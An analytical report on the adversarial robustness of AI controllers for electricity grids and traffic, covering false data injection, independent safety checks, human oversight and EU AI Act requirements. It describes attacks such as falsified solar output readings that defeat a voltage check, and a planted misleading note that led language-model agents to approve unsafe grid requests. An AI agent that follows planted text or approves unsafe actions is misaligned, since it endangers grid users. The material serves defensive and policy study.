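Xia then designed attacks for each check and found a loophole in the direct one. It used genuine voltages, but relied on the solar installations' reported output to predict how much the voltage would rise. Suppose an installation with a capacity of 100 kW is producing 20 kW and asks to add 60 kW. If an attacker makes it report 90 kW, the software calculates that it can add only 10 kW and predicts far too small a rise. Xia closed the loophole by calculating the rise from the operator's output limit instead of the reported output. Attacks adapted to the improved check still got 20% of unsafe requests through, compared with 78% for the estimator-based one.

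If the 20% applied to the calculation above, the model and the check would both fail in 1 case in 500. It may not apply, since Xia chose requests close to the voltage limit and assumed that the attacker couldn't alter the smart meters. The work is also a simulation by a single researcher.

Errors in the records can also make a check unreliable. If the grid model overstates a power line's capacity, the AI model and the check may both approve an overload, even without an attack. Xia suggests first carrying out a quarter or half of the request and comparing the measured change in voltage with the prediction.

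Adding a second learned model doesn't guarantee an independent check. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) notes that backup copies and alternative implementations of learned components can share the same faults, and that using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces this overlap. In a car, radar is therefore a better check on a camera than a second camera network. The Australian Signals Directorate suggests using a second AI agent to check new tasks against policy before the first carries them out. If both agents use the same language model and read the same manipulated text, they may make the same mistake.

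### An operator who can reject advice

Operators can be a good independent check on the model because they know things that aren't in its data, such as that a maintenance crew is working on a line. CISA recommends training staff to compare AI outputs with other evidence, including their own senses and separate voltage or temperature readings. Without such evidence, an operator looking at a screen is as vulnerable to falsified data as the software is.

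Operators also come to trust a model that is usually right. If its advice is wrong once in 1,000 decisions and an operator reviews 20 a day, the operator will see an error every 50 days on average. Careful checking will seem like a waste of time on nearly all days, and approval may become a formality. An attacker benefits from the trust built up during normal operation.

CISA also warns that staff may lose the skills to run equipment without AI, which would weaken manual control as a fallback. The IT Nerd's *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure* (2026) cites a SANS Institute survey in which only 15% of respondents said their organisations could fully sustain manual operations beyond 48 hours. This suggests that many operators couldn't do without automation for long, though the survey doesn't measure the effect of AI.

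Some decisions must be made too quickly for a person to be involved. In the earlier frequency example, a shortfall of 1% took the grid from 50 to 49 hertz in about twenty seconds. An operator could hardly notice the problem, find its cause and choose a response in that time. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that participants in a workshop held by the US standards institute warned that automated attacks and AI agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. Human approval is a much better safeguard for a day-ahead schedule, which an operator can study for an hour.

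### What the agencies recommend

The joint guidance that CISA, the Australian Signals Directorate and their partners published in December 2025 relies heavily on safeguards around the model. Operators should be able to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and should decide in advance which performance and safety thresholds would trigger that switch. Their incident plans should cover how to bypass or replace the AI. The agencies advise particular caution with AI that controls equipment directly, because problems can escalate before anyone notices.

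They recommend testing the AI first in simple simulations, then in more realistic test systems, including ones with hardware in the loop, and only then in the working system. Operators should also know in which situations the model fails and how its false alarms compare with the number of real events. A detector with a 1% false-alarm rate that makes 10,000 checks for each real attack raises about 100 false alarms per attack.

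The guidance is voluntary and leaves operators to choose the thresholds. It recommends alternative sensors but doesn't analyze what happens when the model and its fallback depend on the same false data.

Later guidance is stricter about AI agents. The Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, in a document that the US National Security Agency announced on 30 April (NSA, 2026). It says agents should stop and ask a person when uncertain, and should work under constraints they can't override. High-stakes actions should require both human approval and agreement between several agents.

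Xia's tests with Claude language models partly support enforced constraints. The agents often compared the grid estimate with smart meters on their own initiative, but a misleading note planted in their data led them to approve unsafe requests. An enforced check blocked nearly all of these. When the check was optional, the agents called it in 93% to 100% of cases, and making it compulsory didn't reduce violations further. The check itself missed the remaining violations.

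ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* describes further NSA guidance, from October 2026, that operators in defence and national security should continuously verify users, devices and communications. This could make it harder for attackers to reach the sensors or the fallback controller, but a verified device can still give false readings.

The agencies, too, still want robust models. *Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure Profile* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026), a NIST concept note for future guidance, lists fail-safe operation among the strict requirements of critical infrastructure and emphasises a "heightened need for adversarial robustness in all lifecycle stages".

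### Does the model still need to be robust?

There is a strong case that the model needn't be robust if the safety envelope is sound. The envelope is the set of states from which the fallback can still keep the system safe. If the operator always knows when the system is about to leave the envelope, and the fallback acts in time, it doesn't matter why the model made a mistake. A less robust model would hand over to the fallback more often, which costs money. For example, if Swissgrid had to return from its Autopilot to its human forecasters, its costs would probably rise, but it ran the grid that way for years. Spending the adversarial training budget on protected meters instead might then improve safety more.

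The counterargument is that, in practice, envelopes often depend on the same data as the model. In Xia's simulation, a physically correct check became nearly useless because its inputs were false. The fallback may also take over too late to stop the model from doing damage. And if the fallback can run the grid for only two days, an attacker who keeps triggering it may eventually cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

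The first position seems right for many voltage and balancing controllers, because their safety limits are physical quantities that a few protected meters can measure, and conventional controllers already exist. It works poorly for a learned detector of false data, which is itself one of the safeguards. It also works poorly for a car that relies on cameras alone, because a verified controller can brake reliably for a pedestrian only if the camera system detects one.

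For each way an attacker could mislead the model, an operator can check which safeguard would detect it using data the attacker can't change, and how many seconds that safeguard would have to act. If someone alters a stop sign, for example, the car might detect the change using a stored map that shows a stop sign at that junction. The map wouldn't show a temporary sign at roadworks, so the car would still depend on its perception model there.

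## What the law requires, and of which systems

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be resistant to attack. These include some AI for electricity supply and road traffic, but probably not most of the forecasting tools that grid operators use today. Cars, aircraft and trains come mainly under their own laws. The United States has no comparable AI law for the grid.

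### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

Paragraph 1 requires high-risk systems to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into use under their own name. A grid operator that builds its own controller is therefore a provider. Because the duty covers the whole lifecycle, a test before delivery isn't enough if later changes to the grid make the model less robust.

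Paragraph 2 calls on the European Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, but places no duty on providers. Paragraph 3 requires providers to state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured it. Under Article 13, the instructions must also cover the robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested for, and any foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them.

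Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. The Act calls this robustness, and treats it as distinct from resistance to attacks. Providers may achieve it through redundancy, including backup and fail-safe plans, so the law accepts safeguards outside the model. If a system keeps learning in operation, its provider must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. A balancing model can create such a loop if it learns from imbalances that its own decisions helped to cause.

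Paragraph 5 covers attackers. High-risk systems have to be resilient against unauthorised people who exploit vulnerabilities to alter their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they have to include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for:

- data poisoning
- model poisoning, which is tampering with pre-trained components
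- adversarial examples
- attacks on confidentiality
- flaws in the model

Article 15 doesn't mention adversarial training, set any numerical threshold, such as a minimum accuracy under attack, or specify a perturbation set or a list of attacks to try. Article 9 requires providers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they choose themselves before testing. The Act requires adversarial testing by name only for general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, under Article 55.

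A provider could therefore comply through adversarial training, protected meters, a conventional check on the output, or some combination. This flexibility seems sensible, since adversarial training can reduce accuracy and does little against false readings that no model could recognise. But it leaves open the hardest decision, which is how large an attack the system should withstand. If a forecaster stays within its reserve when an attacker shifts two readings by 0.5 GW, Article 15 does not establish whether 0.5 GW was the right limit.

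The words "where appropriate" also leave room for dispute. A provider whose model reads only well-protected meters could argue that it needs few measures against adversarial examples. That argument would be much weaker for a model that depends on a public weather feed.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left Article 15 unchanged. Under the amendment, high-risk systems also count as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if they fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products in general, and meet its conditions.

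### What counts as a safety component

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system high-risk. Point 2 covers systems that providers intend as safety components for running critical digital infrastructure, managing road traffic, or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water.

Under the amended definition, a component qualifies as a safety component if it is intended to prevent or mitigate risks to people's health and safety or to property, or if its failure or malfunction may endanger them. The European Union also excluded AI used solely for non-safety aspects of matters such as performance optimisation, efficiency or automation, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

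The European Commission had published a narrower interpretation two months earlier, on 19 May, in its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Under the draft, AI in critical infrastructure counts as a safety component only if it directly protects the infrastructure's physical integrity. It must detect dangerous situations or urgent maintenance needs, prevent, limit or mitigate physical harm, or supervise another system that does either. Systems that only inform, support or optimise are excluded.

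The Commission treats dangerous failure as a separate way for AI built into regulated products to qualify as high-risk, according to Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026), but it isn't one for systems on this list. For example, software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance qualifies even if its provider describes its purpose as efficiency, because a failure could cause a fire or produce carbon monoxide.

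It seems odd to apply a stricter test to a boiler than to a national grid. The draft's narrow test for infrastructure is harder to defend now than in May, because the July amendment puts the rule on dangerous failures into an article of the Act. The Commission can point to recital 55, which describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect it, but recitals only help to interpret a law and can't override its articles.

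### Only designated operators

The draft also limits point 2 to AI systems used by organisations that a member state has identified as critical under the Critical Entities Resilience Directive. That directive gave member states until 17 July 2026 to identify the operators whose failure would seriously disrupt essential services.

McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026) notes that the same AI system falls outside point 2 if an undesignated organisation uses it. Two neighbouring cities could run identical traffic-light controllers, with Article 15 applying to only one of them. This is presumably because a failure at a small operator harms fewer people. But when many small operators use the same model, an attacker who finds a weakness in one copy can try it on all the others.

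The Commission derives the designation condition from the Act's definition of critical infrastructure, which refers to the directive. Annex III doesn't mention designation, so a court could reach a different conclusion.

The condition is also awkward for providers because they have to classify a system before they sell it, but operators may keep their designation secret. The European Commission suggests that a designated operator can demand compliance in its purchase contract without giving the reason. A provider who wants to sell to large grid operators would then probably build the system to the high-risk standard from the start.

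### Testing the line on the Commission's examples

The draft contains examples on both sides of the line for traffic and electricity:

| AI system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights | Yes | Directly affects road safety |
| Analyses traffic flow without changing signals | No | Provides insights, and traffic can function without it |
| Detects heavy objects on weak bridges | Yes | A missed object could lead to a collapse |
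| Detects anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load distribution, stability or shutdown | Yes | Listed without a separate explanation |
| Detects anomalies in grid data for an operator to check | No | Only enriches the operator's decisions |
| Warns the control room of a likely outage | No | One precaution among several |
| Forecasts demand for grid optimisation | No | Other systems handle the core safety functions |
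| Forecasts imbalances, for example every 15 minutes | No | No direct link to potential harm |
| Guards grid sites with cameras, radar or drones | Yes | Directly protects the infrastructure |
| Monitors grid networks for cyberattacks | No | Serves only cybersecurity |

The clearest contradiction concerns anomaly detection. Both grid examples analyse operating data to help people make decisions. The Commission's stated reason for treating one as out of scope is that a human operator checks the anomalies, but elsewhere in the same draft it writes that human involvement "has no effect on the classification" under Annex III. Perhaps it means to separate live monitoring of critical functions from analysis for later improvements, which the out-of-scope example also mentions. That would be a reasonable distinction.

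Human involvement can matter indirectly through Article 6(3) of the Act, which exempts systems listed in Annex III that pose no significant risk because, for example, they only do a narrow procedural task or prepare an assessment. But McCann FitzGerald expects this exemption to be of little use for infrastructure, since a system that directly protects a grid does more than preparatory work.

In the outage example, the Commission's argument that a wrong warning doesn't create an outage is true of false alarms, but an attacker would more likely want the system to miss a real problem. Missed detections are what make the system in the bridge example high-risk. The outage detector can still be less critical if the control room has other ways to notice trouble, but that is because of those safeguards, not because the detector's errors are harmless.

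The Commission also treats indirect harm differently for roads and electricity. It counts gridlock and delayed ambulances among the dangers of a similar traffic-control system that communicates with road users. It accepts that a malfunction of the imbalance forecast could mislead the operator and market participants, affect grid stability and disrupt the electricity supply, but finds no direct link to harm.

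The best defence of the forecasting examples is that a bad forecast causes a power cut only if several safeguards fail. The operator holds reserve, automatic controls respond to changes in frequency, and emergency systems disconnect some customers to save the rest. And if every indirect effect on stability counted, almost all control-room software would be high-risk. But an attacker who distorts a forecast may also reduce the reserve, because operators use forecasts to decide how much to buy.

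Learned detectors of false data injection are borderline cases for high-risk classification, although their robustness matters more than that of most grid models. The draft excludes AI that serves only cybersecurity and components designed solely to prevent damage caused by third parties. A detector sold purely as protection against hackers could fall under both exclusions. But site cameras are high-risk even though they protect against intruders. The Commission's cybersecurity example monitors network traffic and works separately from the systems that control the grid. A detector that checks voltages and power flows before an operator acts on them looks more like the high-risk anomaly detector.

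### What follows for a load-balancing system

"Load balancing" can mean anything from forecasting demand to disconnecting customers. Under the draft, a demand or imbalance forecast that an operator uses for planning isn't high-risk. A program that disconnects load to prevent grid collapse is almost certainly high-risk if a designated operator uses it, because its purpose is to prevent harm.

A system that activates reserve automatically is harder to classify. Swissgrid's Autopilot does this, but Switzerland is outside the EU, so no member state can designate Swissgrid. If a designated EU operator used the same design, the provider could describe the system's purpose as lowering costs and rely on the exclusion for optimisation. But the system would also balance supply and demand without human approval, and under the amended Act it would qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety.

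The European Commission writes that AI systems whose joint outputs materially influence a decision count as one system for classification, so the provider couldn't avoid the high-risk class simply by classifying the forecast and the optimiser separately. An imbalance forecast could therefore be high-risk when it feeds an automatic controller but not when an operator reads it.

According to the draft, the assessment should also consider whether a redundant system directly protects the infrastructure and could prevent the harm. If conventional controls would correct any wrong activation in time, the provider has a good argument that the AI isn't a safety component. If that argument holds, Article 15 and its robustness requirement wouldn't apply.

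This is defensible only if the backup works when the model fails, but the draft doesn't require the backup and the model to use separate data. Treating an automatic balancing system as high-risk would be prudent unless tests show that an independent safeguard contains its worst outputs.

An operator that changes a product's intended purpose may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that follow. This could happen if it buys a forecaster intended for planning and connects it to an automatic load-shedding system. Under the amended Article 25, the original provider then has to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one.

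TenneT's tool for reconnecting substations shows that the Act isn't limited to trained models. The July amendment's list of AI types, meant for organisations that assess compliance, includes systems based on search and optimisation. Under the draft, the tool would still probably not be high-risk, because it only advises operators.

AI outside the high-risk class is still subject to security rules. In the EU, large electricity companies have to manage cyber risks under the NIS2 Directive and a dedicated network code for electricity. These rules cover an operator's systems in general, so an operator could apply them to an AI model without testing it against adversarial examples.

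The classification may still change. The European Commission describes its guidelines as non-binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act with final authority. Providers classify their own systems under the supervision of national authorities. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus*, dated 20 November 2026, reports that the consultation closed in July and that the Commission had not yet adopted final guidelines.

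### Dates and systems already in use

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed the rules for grid and traffic AI because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, a few days before the rules were due to apply.

| High-risk systems | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses in Annex III, including electricity supply and road traffic | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
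| AI in regulated products under Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Legal 500 notes that these dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. Providers may therefore have to interpret "appropriate" without finished standards.

The Act applies to systems already in use before these dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. The European Union clarified that this exemption covers every unit of the same type and model. If a provider puts the first unit of a balancing system into service in November 2027, it can sell identical units in 2029 without meeting the requirements for high-risk systems. A designated operator could thus run a high-risk model for many years without Article 15 applying to it.

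Systems intended for public authorities are treated more strictly. Their providers and users have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. This rule should cover AI that a city's road authority uses to control traffic lights. It is less clear whether it covers a state-owned grid company that operates as a business.

The law doesn't settle whether retraining counts as a significant change in design. Monthly retraining with the same inputs and network type probably doesn't count, although it can make the model less robust. Switching a forecaster from advising an operator to activating reserve automatically is probably a significant change.

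The exemption could also discourage operators from improving exempt systems, because adding a learned detector or redesigning the model for adversarial training could bring the whole system under the Act. An authority could reduce this problem by clarifying that security improvements alone don't count as significant changes, if it considers that compatible with the law.

### Why cars, aircraft and trains are different

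A car's perception model can be a safety component and count as high-risk under the Act, but Article 15 doesn't apply to it directly. Annex I lists product laws in two sections. For products in Section A, such as lifts and toys, the Act's requirements apply alongside the product law. Section B covers motor vehicles, civil aviation, railways and marine equipment. For high-risk AI in those products, only a few of the Act's articles apply, mainly the classification rule and the articles that amend the transport laws.

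The EU made this division because transport already has its own approval systems. A manufacturer can't put an airliner into service until an aviation authority has certified its design, and a separate AI approval could duplicate or contradict that decision. Instead, the EU plans to build the AI requirements into the transport laws. When the Commission adopts detailed rules for AI safety components in aviation, for example, it must take into account the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those in Article 15.

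"Take into account" is weaker than "apply", because it lets the Commission adapt the requirements. The timing is also open, since the sector laws will incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course", according to the recitals of Regulation 2026/1744. Machinery, which the same regulation moved to Section B, has a firm deadline of 2 August 2028.

For aircraft, relying on sector law may be the safer choice. Aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failure conditions per hour is far more demanding and precise than "appropriate". Testing alone can't confirm that an aircraft meets this limit, so the manufacturer must explain what else makes it safe.

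The law leaves a larger gap for cars. UN Regulation No. 155, which applies to new cars in the EU, requires manufacturers to manage cybersecurity risks throughout a vehicle's life and to test their security measures before approval. It mainly addresses hacking of the vehicle's electronics and communications. An attacker can try to mislead the perception model without hacking either, for example by putting stickers on a stop sign, and the regulation sets no level of adversarial robustness for that model.

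Member states can now allow real-world tests of whether AI in transport products meets Articles 8 to 15 of the Act, under a plan agreed with the responsible authority. These tests could give evidence of how well such systems meet Article 15 before the sector laws require them to.

Which law applies depends on the product, even when the attack is the same. For example, false position messages could mislead both a traffic-light controller and the cars around it. Annex III covers the controller if a designated road authority uses it, while vehicle law covers the cars. Road traffic is the only kind of traffic Annex III mentions, so AI that schedules trains from a control centre isn't on the list.

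### The United States

Operators of the high-voltage grid in the United States must follow reliability standards from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission approves. Violations can lead to large fines. The standards apply to the bulk power system, broadly equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. States regulate local distribution, so the standards generally would not cover a voltage controller for a local grid, like the one Chung and Zhang trained.

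NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection standards require operators to restrict access to important computer systems, control changes to them, look for vulnerabilities and manage risks from suppliers. They apply whether or not a system contains AI. A device is in scope if its failure or misuse would harm the reliable operation of the grid within 15 minutes. Operators can't take redundant grid equipment into account when they assess that harm. Under the Commission's draft, by contrast, a backup can help keep an AI system out of the high-risk class.

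An automatic balancing system would probably meet the 15-minute test, while a day-ahead forecast probably wouldn't. Even for systems in scope, these standards mainly protect the computers and their connections, and do little about a weather feed that is already false when it arrives. Other NERC standards require operators to have procedures for handling poor-quality real-time data, but none appears to require adversarial training or tests with adversarial examples.

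NERC has issued guidance on AI in real-time operation, but no binding standard specific to it. The guidance treats AI as a tool to support system operators, not replace them. NERC's binding standards do require grid operators to staff their real-time control positions with NERC-certified people, but those people don't have to approve every automatic action. Conventional software has adjusted the output of American power stations every few seconds for decades without such approval. The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners recommends more human control over AI than NERC's standards require, but it is voluntary.

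## How compliance is expected to be verified

Under the EU AI Act, a company that develops high-risk AI for a power grid or a traffic system decides for itself whether the system is robust enough. No outside body has to examine the system before an operator starts using it. The company must record its tests and reasoning so that an authority can check them later. However, most of the European standards meant to define a good test are unfinished.

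### From the test plan to the declaration

From December 2027, if a voltage controller developed for a designated grid operator counts as a safety component, the company that developed it must complete several steps before selling it.

The company first chooses metrics and thresholds, because Article 9 requires testing against values set in advance. Suppose it commits to a failure rate below 0.1% and then finds one failure in 3,000 test situations. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.16%, so the controller misses the target. If the company could set the threshold afterwards, it would choose 0.2% and pass. But nobody outside the company has to approve the threshold, so it could also have chosen 0.2% from the start.

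The company then writes the technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act requires it to describe the controller's design, training data, robustness metrics and cybersecurity measures, and to include test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. If the company hasn't applied a harmonised standard, it must describe how else it met the requirements. Under the July 2026 amendment, available on EUR-Lex, small and medium-sized companies and slightly larger "small mid-caps" can provide this information in a simplified form, although their controllers can do as much damage as a large manufacturer's.

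Next, in the conformity assessment, the company checks that its quality management system meets the Act, that the documentation shows compliance, and that its development process and monitoring plan match the documentation. The guide *eu ai act conformity assessment* points out that a company can't produce this material during the assessment, which only reveals whether it did the work beforehand. The procedure doesn't require the company to attack the controller again or to let anyone else do so.

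Finally, the company signs an EU declaration of conformity, which makes it responsible for the controller's compliance, and adds the CE marking. It also has to register the controller at national level, as with other critical-infrastructure systems, rather than in the EU database used for most systems listed in Annex III. This makes it harder for attackers to find out which grids use which controller, and also for independent researchers who might want to test it.

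A substantial modification requires a new assessment. VDE, the German electrical engineering association, notes an exception for changes that the provider planned and documented in advance. The company could therefore include monthly retraining in its original file, along with the tests each new version must pass. This works well if the tests include attacks, but if they measure only average accuracy, the controller could become less robust every month without requiring a new assessment.

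### Checks while the controller is in use

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the company to keep collecting data on the controller's performance after the sale. The data won't show a loss of robustness unless the monitoring plan includes repeated attack tests.

The company must also report serious incidents to the authorities. It has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A near miss may not count as a serious incident. If protection relays stop an overvoltage caused by false readings, control-room staff may blame a faulty meter, and the authorities may never hear about it.

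Market surveillance authorities in each member state enforce the Act. They can demand the technical documentation and the training and test data, and they can order the company to correct or withdraw the controller. Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. An authority needs a reason to use these powers. It also needs staff who can tell a serious robustness test from a weak one, and such people are scarce.

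### Should developers assess their own systems?

Article 43(2), as reproduced by springlex, requires providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III to use internal control, "which does not provide for the involvement of a notified body". Critical infrastructure is point 2. A notified body is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products for conformity. The July amendment rewrote only paragraph 3 of Article 43, which covers AI in regulated products, so the rule for infrastructure is unchanged.

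An outside body can still take part in verification under the Cyber Resilience Act, which keeps its own procedures for certain products, such as firewalls and smart-meter gateways. An ordinary voltage controller doesn't appear to be one of these products.

The provider of a grid controller can assess its own compliance without applying any standard. The rules are stricter for some products that contain high-risk AI, such as toys. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards, but under the amended Article 43, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or Commission specifications that cover all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Until those exist, the maker of such a toy would need an outside assessor.

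There are good reasons for self-assessment. The Act's recitals point out that professional certifiers have mostly worked on product safety, where the risks are different, and say that limiting outside assessment is suitable for an initial phase. The developer also knows the model best and can test it after every retraining. A certifier might need months to assess each version, and the operator would have to share sensitive information about its grid with another organisation.

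The main argument against self-assessment is that developers have a poor record of testing their own defences. Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen defences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive attack designed by their own developers, and Croce and Hein found that nearly all the published models they tested were less robust than originally reported. Most of these developers were researchers with no product to sell, and a company with a delivery date has more reason to stop looking for attacks once its controller passes. If a grid operator builds its own controller, the same organisation develops the system, assesses it and depends on it.

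However, a notified body that only read the documentation would probably have missed the same weaknesses, because finding them required new attacks. An outside check would be much more useful if it included an attack test, and seems most justified for systems that act without human approval. The European Commission can extend outside assessment to critical infrastructure through a delegated act, which changes parts of a law without passing a new one. Until then, an operator can require an independent attack test in its purchase contract.

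### What the European standards add

A harmonised standard gives providers a more precise target than the Act does. Using it is voluntary, but authorities must presume that a provider who follows it meets the requirements it covers, unless they have evidence otherwise. The presumption applies only once the European Commission has cited the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, notes that in May 2023 the Commission asked two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the AI Act standards.

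The standard on quality management, EN 18286, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July, and Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026) reports that the Commission cited it on 14 October. The standard covers how a company organises its work, including how it monitors products after sale. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), the presumption of conformity covers Article 17, which requires a quality management system. It doesn't extend to Article 15, so a company could follow EN 18286 carefully and still sell a controller that a simple PGD attack defeats.

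The standards most relevant to adversarial robustness are at earlier stages:

| Document | Subject | Status | Presumption of conformity |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | Cited in October 2026 | Article 17 only |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity of AI | Draft; public enquiry ended in July 2026 | None yet |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | Draft | None yet |
| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | New project in August 2026 | None yet |
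| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Formal methods for neural networks | Published in 2023 | None |
| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Statistical methods for neural networks | Draft of December 2025 | None |

The draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, came out on 15 May 2026 and was open for comment until 15 July, according to the German standards institute DIN's catalogue entry *Artificial intelligence* (2026). There appears to be no final version yet.

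The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), sets out a process in which a provider examines the system's circumstances, vulnerabilities and threats, chooses measures, then runs tests and prepares documentation. It groups the measures by the attacks and flaws named in Article 15, including data poisoning and adversarial examples. For each group, it covers how to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control the attack or flaw. Control means limiting the consequences, so an operator could probably count a conventional fallback controller as a control measure.

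The document's clause on adversarial testing covers the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about what the attacker knows. This is an improvement on Article 15, which doesn't require providers to state such assumptions. Other clauses cover red-team testing and when in a system's life the provider has to test it. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it is very unlikely to set pass marks for every type of AI. The provider will probably still have to decide how large an attack the system must withstand.

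According to the introduction, the document "does not provide guarantees against all possible attacks", and providers can replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable if they justify this in their documentation. A provider could therefore use a protected meter instead of adversarial training, which may be the better choice. But it could also use this flexibility to avoid an expensive measure, and nobody outside the company has to review the justification before the system goes into use.

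The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a "small perturbation" compared with a typical or expected one. In the toy grid with two meters, the most damaging false readings were large and consistent with each other, so a provider who tested only small alterations would miss them. The draft's broader term, model evasion, has no size limit. The final version would be more useful for grids if it made clear that tests must cover large alterations too.

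It also leaves conventional IT security to other standards. This division is sensible, but false data injection can involve both conventional security and the model's robustness, since an attacker may hack into meters and then use them to mislead the model. A provider who treats these as separate problems could overlook that securing the meters better might be the best way to protect the model.

Because the Act uses "robustness" for resistance to faults and errors, a voltage controller would also need a robustness standard. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 4 August 2026 as the project start date for the robustness part, prEN 18229-5. A draft of the logging part is already available in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* (2026).

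That leaves 16 months between the start of the robustness project and when the rules begin to apply to grid AI. EN 18286 was cited about eleven weeks after CEN-CENELEC's announcement. At the same pace, CEN-CENELEC would have to publish the robustness standard by mid-September 2027 for it to be cited by the time the rules apply. The Commission can adopt its own common specifications if standards are late, but writing those also takes time.

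### The international standards for testing neural networks

Two parts of the international standard ISO/IEC 24029 describe methods in more detail. Neither gives a presumption of conformity, but a company could use them to design its tests.

Part 2 covers formal methods, which require the company to first specify exactly how the network should respond to an alteration. Part 3 covers statistical methods, which test samples and can work with a less precise specification. The draft of Part 3, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), states that its methods can't give the guarantees that formal methods can.

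Both parts distinguish several properties that a company might want to show. A network is stable if altering its input leaves its output unchanged. Sensitivity concerns how much the output changes, and relevance concerns which inputs influence it. Reachability concerns whether a controller that works in a loop with its surroundings can bring them into a certain set of states, such as whether any series of decisions by a voltage controller can push the voltage above 105%.

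The draft warns that sampling may miss dangerous series of decisions and recommends sampling for reachability only when there are few enough possible outputs. Chung and Zhang's voltage controller set twenty inverters. If each had five settings, there would be about 95 trillion combinations at every step, not counting the batteries and transformers. For such a controller, proving that a simple fallback works seems more realistic than sampling the network's decisions.

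The draft requires companies to set and justify their own threshold before each assessment, considering the task, the context and good practice. For direct tests, a system counts as robust if its failure rate is below the threshold. A company that chose 5% could call a controller robust even if it failed in 4% of situations, or about 1,400 of the 35,040 quarter-hours in a year.

One way to verify robustness is to measure how much performance drops under unusual conditions. This can mislead if the system already performs poorly under normal conditions. Suppose an attack raises demand forecaster A's error from 1.2 GW to 1.3 GW and forecaster B's from 0.3 GW to 0.8 GW. A would look more robust because its error rose less, but B would be much safer because its error stays within a 1 GW reserve, which A's exceeds even without an attack. An operator should therefore also set a limit on the total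 error.

The weakest part for this purpose is the two-sentence clause on measuring adversarial robustness. It suggests counting how often a network misclassifies inputs that have been altered by up to a fixed amount, using FGSM, PGD or other methods. That suits an image classifier better than a forecaster or a voltage controller, which doesn't sort inputs into classes. The clause doesn't call for adaptive attacks or for alterations that respect the power flow equations, so a company could follow it exactly and learn little about how its system would withstand a serious attacker.

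The draft is more helpful on what to record. Companies have to document the intended conditions of use, the criteria for unusual circumstances and their reasons for choosing the test data. They also have to test meaningful combinations of disturbances, such as a broken sensor during a storm. The draft recommends checking the network again after moving it to different hardware, because changes in rounding can affect its robustness. During operation, companies should repeat the assessment on fresh data with the original thresholds, and do so more often for high-risk uses.

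### Is the requirement too vague to test?

Critics of Article 15 object that "an appropriate level" of robustness can't be tested, because a test needs a pass mark. Nolte and colleagues, writing partly for the people who draft the standards, also found shortcomings in the article's provisions on robustness and cybersecurity.

Suppose two laboratories test the same voltage controller. One changes each reading by up to 1% and finds no failures. The other allows consistent false readings from six meters, and the controller fails in a third of the situations. Each can argue that its test was appropriate. If the company reports only the first result, an authority would struggle to prove a breach.

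The wording is vague because the law covers both grid controllers and software that sorts job applications, and a single threshold for all high-risk AI would make no sense. Courts and engineers regularly work with terms like "reasonable" and "state of the art". But those terms work best where there is an established practice to compare with, and there is hardly any for the adversarial robustness of grid models.

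As a remedy, critics have proposed standards for specific uses. A standard for voltage control in local grids could specify which meters the tester should treat as exposed, which plausibility checks stay on, how much computing time the attacks get and which voltages count as a failure. The two laboratories would then run comparable tests.

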